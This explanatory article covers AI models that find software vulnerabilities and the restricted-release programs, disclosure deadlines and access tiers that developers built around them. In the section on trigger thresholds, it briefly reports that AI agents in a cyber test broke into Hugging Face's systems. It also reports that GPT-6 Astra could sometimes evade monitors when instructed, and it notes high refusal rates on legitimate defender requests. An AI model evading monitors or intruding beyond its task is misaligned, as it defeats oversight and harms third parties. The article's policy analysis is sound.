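# Narrow superhuman AI in cybersecurity and the policy of restricted release

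## What it means for AI to be superhuman at one task

A narrow superhuman system is an AI system, such as a chess engine, that outperforms the best human experts at one kind of task without matching people across tasks in general. The idea became important in practice for computer security in 2026, because some AI models now find software flaws, and sometimes build working attacks on them, as well as or better than most human specialists. This skill is useful both to people who repair software and to people who break into it. Several developers have responded with restricted release, which means giving a model, or its full cyber abilities, only to approved users. In April 2026, Anthropic released the language model Claude Mythos Preview, at first only to selected partners and open-source developers under its Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*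 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company did this so that defenders could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

### Breadth and performance

To call an AI "superhuman", we have to specify the task and the people it is compared with. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, specifies both in a grid for rating progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The grid separates breadth from performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from level 0, which covers software with no AI in it, such as a calculator, to level 5.

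| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
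| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None; this cell is "artificial superintelligence" |

The percentiles refer only to adults who already have the skill, which for finding security flaws means trained security researchers. Beating 99% of the general public would show very little, since most people cannot find such flaws at all.

Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, are clear cases of narrow superhuman AI because each does one task better than any person. The boundary between this level and the one below is less certain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, counts Deep Blue as an early superhuman system because it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the grid places it one level lower. Morris and colleagues call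 their placements in the grid approximate and say that firm ones would require a standardized benchmark, which they did not provide. Reports of superhuman hacking may likewise differ in what they claim, since one may rest on a single won contest and another on a consistent lead over every specialist.

Whether an AI model counts as superhuman also depends on the tools each side may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human in the comparison may use tools, but suggest following real practice, so a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. Security researchers already use automation such as fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and detect crashes, so an AI model should be compared with an expert who has a fuzzer. The model also relies on a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory, checks and a way to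 divide work. A score therefore measures the model and harness together.

### A general system with one high peak

Stockfish plays chess and nothing else. A language model that excels at finding software flaws also writes essays and translates letters, so it belongs in the general column. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and report that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for its security skills, which emerged from broader gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. (Whether a developer could separate the skill from the rest is a question of its own.)

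The grid's general column rates a system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so it can hide exceptional skill at one task. A model that finds security flaws better than any living specialist but performs like a median skilled adult at most other work would be rated "Competent AGI", the same as an otherwise similar model with no talent for security. Morris and colleagues anticipated this and asked developers to publish the mixture of levels in each model's documentation. They also warned that the order in which a system acquires skills may affect safety, for example if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

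Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), try to refine the grid by proposing several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, they object that the grid treats generality as binary, when systems differ in how many tasks they master and how varied those tasks are. Their scale better describes systems between narrow and general, but it still measures how much a system can do, while the important fact for release policy is where the system is strongest.

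*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as "jagged", with "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and adds that users have trouble telling which one they are in. It cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly considers current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. It reserves "superintelligence" for superhuman ability across virtually all domains, which excludes AlphaFold.

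Even within cybersecurity, an AI's ability can vary widely from task to task. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) defines cybersecurity superintelligence as surpassing the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines, including cryptography, forensics and hardware security. The researchers, most of whom work at Alias Robotics, a company that builds AI for cybersecurity, compared their own agent with human experts on 54 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles that a player solves by breaking into a prepared target and retrieving a secret string. On reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates, the agent needed nine minutes in total and the humans almost five days. On cryptography the humans took about half as long as the agent, and they were also somewhat faster at exploiting programs. The agent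 dates from 2025 and newer models are much stronger, but results that vary this much within one profession make "superhuman at cybersecurity" too vague a claim to test. Evaluators who want something closer to a real intrusion use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which they can safely test a multi-step attack.

### From discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, contained one for 27 years, until Mythos Preview found it in the weeks before the model's announcement. The flaw was then a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker did not know about it and no fix existed. Carlini and colleagues describe putting the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code and asking it to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code,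 identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. A final copy of the model then judged whether the reported flaw was real and worth attention. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 altogether and produced several dozen other findings. Maintainers and attackers can both benefit from this ability because finding a vulnerability takes the same work for either.

Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit, a working means of using it, are different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that an attacker needs both. The OpenBSD flaw would have let an attacker crash affected machines remotely. The same model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In June 2026 Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most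 of which measure exploit-building. It knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models could still score much higher.

A full exploit is most directly useful to attackers. Defenders benefit from a limited demonstration, or proof of concept, because it confirms that a suspected flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first.

Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and waiting, usually up to 90 days, before publishing. CERT/CC, which coordinates such reports, lists six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Governments support the practice. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*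 covers advice from two US security agencies and their Japanese and Dutch counterparts, and notes that many organizations still give outside researchers no clear way to report a flaw.

Reporting a flaw privately favors defenders as long as no attacker finds it before it is fixed. AI has made that kind of rediscovery more likely. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, which hunts for vulnerabilities, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that malicious parties are more likely than before to find the same ones. The team will therefore cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) moves directly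 to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) also cites the greater chance of rediscovery as the reason. The full rules, in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, apply to reports made from January 1, 2027. They allow 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and set a target of seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Shorter deadlines leave attackers less time to exploit a flaw before it is made public, but some flaws will become public before slow or overworked maintainers have fixed them.

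A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and OpenBSD now has one for the 27-year-old flaw. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study the change to work out what was wrong. Security researchers call a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched an "N-day". Silvanovich now considers it "reasonable, though imperfect" to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. Since 2021 Project Zero has allowed 30 extra days for a patch to reach users. Silvanovich thinks this allowance is no longer meaningful and is even risky, because it creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still expects to wait about 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The wait probably does little to hinder attackers with a capable model, though it may slow those without one.

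A patch protects only those who install it. Project Zero calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap. Installing a patch helps only defenders, but the finder has the least control over this step, which CERT/CC assigns to the deployer, meaning whoever runs the software.

Much of this work is dual-use, meaning it helps both defense and attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models on 430 tasks built from existing vulnerabilities, covering analysis, proof of concept and exploit, and proposes such testing as a gate before public release. Its premise is that the help a maintainer needs to diagnose a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. A developer who wants to help only the maintainer has to know who is using the model and restrict access accordingly.

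### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let outsiders study and audit the model more but leave the developer with less control.

Under the most restrictive release policy, a company uses the model internally and nobody else can examine it. This limits misuse, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that it also weakens defense, which then depends on one vendor's private decisions about whom to help.

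The next option is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through a web page or a programming interface. The developer can log activity, limit its rate, cut people off and add safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Shevlane named this approach in *Structured access* (2022), which describes "controlled, arm's length interactions" in place of open distribution, so that people can use the safe capabilities without gaining the dangerous ones. The approach requires the developer to restrict what users do and to keep them from modifying the system to get around the restrictions.

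In a trusted-access program, a developer vets users and gives those it approves cyber abilities that it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber combines identity checks, a route for companies and an invitation-only track for researchers who need fewer restrictions. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* treats it as a middle option. By May 2026 OpenAI had described expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Vetting works less well for models that users download, because an approved user can pass on the files. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its first hosted release in 2022.

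A developer can instead restrict a model by releasing it in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes the intervals as time to analyze risks and benefits before releasing each larger model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recounts that several researchers replicated the work in whole or in part during those months, and that one of them announced plans to publish the result. When OpenAI released the largest version that November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that motivated actors could copy such models anyway. This outcome does not show whether the caution was useful or needless.

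Staging has a newer form in which defenders get the model first and the public later. Its purpose is a head start, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers lack. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states what such a window must achieve:

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

Here T_P is the time at which the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection, T_S is the time at which sophisticated attackers obtain a comparable model by some other route, and τ is the date of public release. Early access doesn't count in this condition until protection is in place. If defenders need four months and attackers need three, a public release scheduled for month twelve gives defenders no exclusive head start.

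Open weights are the least restricted form of release. Anyone can download the model's parameters, and the developer can neither recall them nor monitor their use. Outsiders can inspect the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards, although Commey expects default safeguards to keep some value against casual misuse. The largest models need hardware that few people own, so releasing the weights does not immediately let everyone run them.

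People disagree about how to release a model with superhuman security skills. Some would give defenders access first, some favor wide access, some would assess whole systems rather than single models, and others would put release under government control. The choice depends largely on questions of fact: whether the models outperform human experts, whether hacking skill can be separated from general ability, how long defenders can keep a lead over attackers, whether maintainers and users fix flaws while access is restricted, and whether the restrictions prevent unauthorized access.

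## The case for giving defenders access first

Supporters of a defenders-first policy expect attackers to eventually have AI models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A developer that builds such a model early cannot prevent this, but it can choose who uses its model in the meantime. Supporters want the first users to be the people who maintain software that many others depend on. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each adopted a version of this policy.

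### A dangerous transition

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's program for defenders in April, says that many software flaws went unnoticed for years because only a few specialists could find and exploit them. AI models have cut the cost and skill required, and Anthropic expected this ability to spread soon, perhaps to developers who would not deploy it safely. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

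Supporters are more optimistic about the long run. They compare AI models with automated testing tools such as fuzzers. Attackers use fuzzers too, but software makers now routinely run them on their own code, and supporters think fuzzers have helped defenders more than attackers. AI models could likewise check new code before release, so that fewer flaws reach users. Anthropic also suggests using models to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of programming errors.

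The danger comes from software already in use, much of which was written before these models existed. An attacker with a capable model could start searching it at once, and may need only one usable flaw. A defender has to confirm each finding, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Anthropic thinks defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while the models will probably improve a great deal within months. An early start would let defenders repair some of the old software before attackers have similar tools.

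Supporters would give early access to a fairly small group because so many people rely on the same software. A few operating systems, browsers and open-source libraries run on most of the world's computers, so a patch from one maintainer can protect millions of people who never use the model. Anthropic chose its partners with this in mind, and estimated that for most of those it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Releasing the model to everyone on the same day would give attackers access as early as these maintainers.

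OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes a similar argument but puts more weight on reaching many defenders quickly. OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk, but considers it worth taking to speed up defense. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) starts with institutions. It describes an "adaptation window" in which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms can strengthen their systems before attackers exploit new capabilities.

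Anthropic intends to widen access. In June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Giving defenders access first succeeds only if they finish useful repairs before attackers catch up, which is Commey's condition for a head start. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In October, Anthropic (2026) added that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Defenders therefore need more than a model that finds flaws, and Anthropic says it is shifting its support toward repairs.

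### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026 with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave its Mythos Preview model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners use the model to scan their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to run penetration tests, which are authorized attacks that show how an intruder could get in. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

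In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many of them work in sectors that the original group barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July.

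Volunteers and small foundations maintain much of the open-source software that large companies use, and access to a model does not give them the time or staff to deal with its findings. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations in April. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a fund of $35 million in credits, partly for patching flaws in widely used projects. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free regular scans. The credits pay for the use of AI models, so they help maintainers most where a model can do the work, for example by drafting a patch, though someone still has to review it.

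The August announcement also describes a way to help defenders without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work. Business customers can instead submit code they own to Claude Security, where Mythos 5 scans it and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve each patch, and the customer cannot ask Mythos to build an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to put the model inside their products in the same way. This could extend the benefits well beyond the approved partners. But a list of unpatched flaws is also valuable to an attacker, so the safety of this approach depends heavily on whether customers really own the code they submit.

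### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it intended to refine them on a less risky Opus model. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. Such safeguards had to stop attackers without blocking legitimate work, which is difficult for requests that could serve either purpose.

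Anthropic then released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and blocked dual-use cyber work, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to vetted users. (A US government directive suspended access to both in June, but by August Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos 5.) Releasing two versions lets the public use the model's other abilities without waiting for precise safeguards, because Fable can refuse a wide range of security work. Some legitimate users therefore get less help. This approach also offers less protection than withholding the model altogether, since anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach the abilities they block.

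Anthropic has since relaxed some of the public restrictions. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. The model still redirects requests for penetration testing or exploits to Opus models, which have their own cyber safeguards.

The arrangement extends beyond Fable and Mythos to Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale and which Anthropic described in October as its most capable cyber model so far. The public version blocks most cyber work, while approved users get a version with fewer restrictions. The cyber help a user gets can therefore depend more on approval than on the choice of model.

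### The three tiers since October

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing program that relaxed safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduces three tiers of access, all including Mythos 5.1 and newer models. The tiers differ in what work they permit and who can apply, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks an organization's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses.

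| Tier | Who can apply | Main work permitted | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms and organizations with their own red teams | Authorized attacks, exploit development | Up to 75 |
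| Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | High-risk testing that the other tiers block | Up to 25 |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Other applicants for that tier must show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most infrastructure operators. It aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

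Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users. Approved users are also still subject to Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology. They may get refusals even for permitted work, because the company is still reducing false alarms.

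Users approved for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accept increased surveillance in exchange for models without their filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic normally retains users' data to look for misuse, and people may review activity that its automated systems flag. Some organizations are exempt from data retention for internal work. Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

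An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons for refusing an organization. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm the applicant's identity and whether someone might divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A company that does real defensive work for a military could therefore have trouble getting access, so "defender" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech.

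### OpenAI's and Google's programs

OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber program Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches, while Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Red is for organizations and requires stronger verification. OpenAI forbids members to use either tier for customers or outside users, and directs companies that want to do this to a separate partner program.

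OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were then facing high refusal rates from the leading AI models. Refusals can come from software that filters requests outside the model or from the model's own training. Blue removed the outside filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, but the model still refused many dual-use requests because of its training. OpenAI therefore trained a specialized version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Red customers.

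OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced work, such as exploit development. Blue access barely raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate, from 1.5% with its usual safeguards to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests. These rates reflect how often the models helped or refused, and are weak evidence of how well they did the work.

OpenAI introduced a stronger specialized model on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. At first only some Red customers could use it, and they needed a separate approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks. The program thus stages access even among approved users.

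Google launched its Fairwind Program on September 2 with more than 650 partners. They received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialized model, and CodeMender, a harness that helps it find, verify and fix flaws. The Hacker News quotes two Google managers who say the company prioritized fixing flaws over offensive abilities such as exploitation. If a model is much better at repair than attack, its developer can share it more widely at less risk. But Shao reports that Google has also begun to offer vetted defenders its most advanced general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. This makes Fairwind more like the other two programs.

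Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets conditions similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It permits reverse engineering, malware analysis and authorized attack simulations for defense or academic research. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may give the model only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell access. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google lists no way for individuals to get access in its published terms, which direct applicants to their Google Cloud account team.

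### What triggers a restriction

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The 2025 version rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber the same rating.

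The "Critical" level is higher. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

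GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, because a malicious user could direct the model to attack something, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody asked for. The second danger exists inside the company even before release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

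OpenAI announced the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra on September 3. Some Daybreak organizations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Critical is the highest risk rating in OpenAI's framework. It calls for stronger safeguards, but the company may still release the model broadly if it judges that they reduce the risk of severe harm enough.

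The difference between Astra and OpenAI's Cyber models is how readily they help with dangerous work. The public version of Astra refuses much of the advanced cyber work that the model could do. In late November, OpenAI still offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Red customers and was working on extending them to Blue. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from Astra and gave it the same Critical rating, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports, but released it only to approved customers. Even GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has a lower rating, is unavailable to ordinary users who can use Astra.

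This approach makes broad release depend heavily on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the rest, OpenAI relies on outside filters, account monitoring and action against abusive users. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, and that it could sometimes evade monitors in tests when instructed to. OpenAI still judged it better aligned overall, because it was more likely to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized task.

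OpenAI warned that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that do not appear related to security. A company that releases a dangerous model broadly has to impose some of these interruptions on everyone, but withholding the model would deny everyone its other benefits.

### Commercial interests

A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also advertising how powerful the model is. Critics may therefore suspect that restricted release is marketing. This suspicion deserves an answer because the companies making the safety argument also sell the models.

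Proponents can reply that the abilities are real and that restriction is costly for developers. Anthropic has published details of flaws that maintainers have since patched, including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let outsiders confirm later that it had the details at the time. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and paid for much of its partners' early use. OpenAI delayed Astra and accepted that its safeguards would annoy some paying customers.

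The patched flaws are good evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but they do not show why the company restricted access. The financial sacrifice is also hard to measure, because providing $100 million in credits may cost Anthropic less than that, and partners who build their security work around the model may keep paying for it afterward. Anthropic already bills business customers for Mythos scans at its usual token rates.

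All three companies have reasons to want this business. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI has released four specialized cyber models this year and hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, a day after disclosing a confidential filing for a possible stock market listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). A prominent security program could help attract investors, though the timing doesn't prove that this was the motive.

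A commercial motive does not refute the safety argument, since a company can profit from a justified restriction, but it is a reason to be careful about letting the developer alone judge how dangerous its model is and who deserves access. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and may gain an advantage from the model over competitors that lack it. Under the October rules, a security firm also needs Anthropic's separate approval for each product or service it wants to offer customers through the program. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be the best home for large security projects like this.

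## The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access argue that restricting a model can delay defenders more than attackers. An intelligence service or a large criminal group that cannot get a powerful model from its developer may find a comparable one elsewhere. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library is less likely to find one. If attackers find a substitute first, the restriction leaves most defenders without one when they need it.

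Critics of restriction disagree about the remedy. Some want developers to offer their strongest models to all customers with fewer blocks on security work, while still hosting the models and monitoring their use. Others want open weights. Many would accept vetting if it were fairer and admitted more people. Opposing today's access rules therefore does not always mean supporting release to everyone.

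### Other routes to the same ability

According to Commey, a sophisticated attacker could get around a restriction by stealing the model's weights, buying access through an intermediary or using a comparable model from another country. The attacker could also distill a hosted model, which means training a new model on the hosted model's outputs. These routes take money, expertise or a willingness to break rules. Small defenders usually lack the money and expertise, and they have to stay within the law.

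Attackers and defenders can both legally obtain open-weight models, but experts get more out of them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote in the first months of Project Glasswing that attackers could not simply ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign. But such models were already speeding up offensive work for expert users, and stronger ones have appeared since.

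Hardware costs give powerful attackers a further advantage. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 AI accelerators, according to Commey. A government can afford that hardware, but a small hospital cannot. This supports the claim that powerful attackers can get access to capable models more easily than small defenders can, but it also weakens the case for open weights as the remedy.

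### Defenders outside the chosen group

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, written a few weeks after Project Glasswing began, raises concerns about organizations outside the project, such as schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford the best defenses or replace old systems that have no patches. Many of them may move to cloud services run by the few large companies with early access to powerful models. That could make them safer, but it would also make much of the world's computing depend on those companies.

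The same article reports that European governments had little access to Mythos and questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Anthropic's expansion to more than 15 countries in June addressed part of this complaint, but the company still decides who qualifies, together with the US government for the least restricted tier. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start that "leaves too much to individual companies' judgment". It proposes government rules, investment in the organizations least able to protect themselves and an international strategy that gives allies access, but it does not propose releasing the model to everyone.

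Open-source maintainers have a particular grievance because large companies build products on their code. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, was not part of Glasswing. According to the security vendor Liverton Security, he complained that the first group omitted many projects on which the internet depends. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, similarly argues that large vendors can meet the conditions for access to OpenAI's November model, while independent maintainers receive the flaw reports such tools produce but may be unable to use the tools themselves.

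The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* starts from the same inequality but views the program more favorably. It argues that advanced security tools used to be a luxury for organizations with large budgets, and that Glasswing offers maintainers a way to get them. The October changes strengthened this argument, since individual maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier and projects can request free scans.

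Small applicants still face more obstacles than large ones. Under Anthropic's rules, individuals cannot apply for the tier that permits exploit development, however skilled they are. A penetration testing firm can qualify with an established credential, such as full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work. These checks make it harder for an attacker to pose as a security firm, but they also exclude some honest newcomers. A large company can meet them with paperwork it already has.

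### The dispute over sharing findings

An organization without access to Mythos could still benefit if a Glasswing partner told it about a flaw in software they both used. In May 2026, a dispute arose over whether partners were allowed to do this. Their original agreements with Anthropic required them to keep findings inside the program.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to cancel the part of the company's non-disclosure agreement that stopped organizations from warning others about flaws they used Mythos to find. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) includes the letter. Gottheimer argued that a large utility or hospital that uses Mythos to find a flaw should be able to warn smaller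 organizations in its industry that rely on similar software, some of which may never get access to the model or have the means to use it. He also urged OpenAI to give members of its own program the same freedom.

Anthropic gave a different account of the restriction. According to Techzine, its spokesperson told reporters that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic had written confidentiality into its agreements with partners at their request. The partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attracting attackers if their participation became known. Both concerns are plausible. A bank that reveals an unpatched flaw in its own systems, for example, makes it easier for attackers to exploit.

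On May 18 Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing partners could share information with others who might have the same vulnerabilities, as Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Partners may now disclose that they belong to the program and may share findings, tools, practices and code at their discretion. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists regulators, open-source maintainers and the press among the permitted recipients. Partners must still follow coordinated disclosure norms.

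Quartz (2026) reports that Gottheimer sent the letter on a Monday and that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. The letter therefore probably did not start the change, although Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to it. Lawmakers and others were already pressing for a change.

The new rules help most when many organizations run the same software. Quartz reports that US banks with access to Mythos have passed findings to community and regional banks that lack it. But a warning about a shared program does not reveal flaws in code that a small bank wrote for itself. To find those, the bank needs a capable model or someone who will scan its code.

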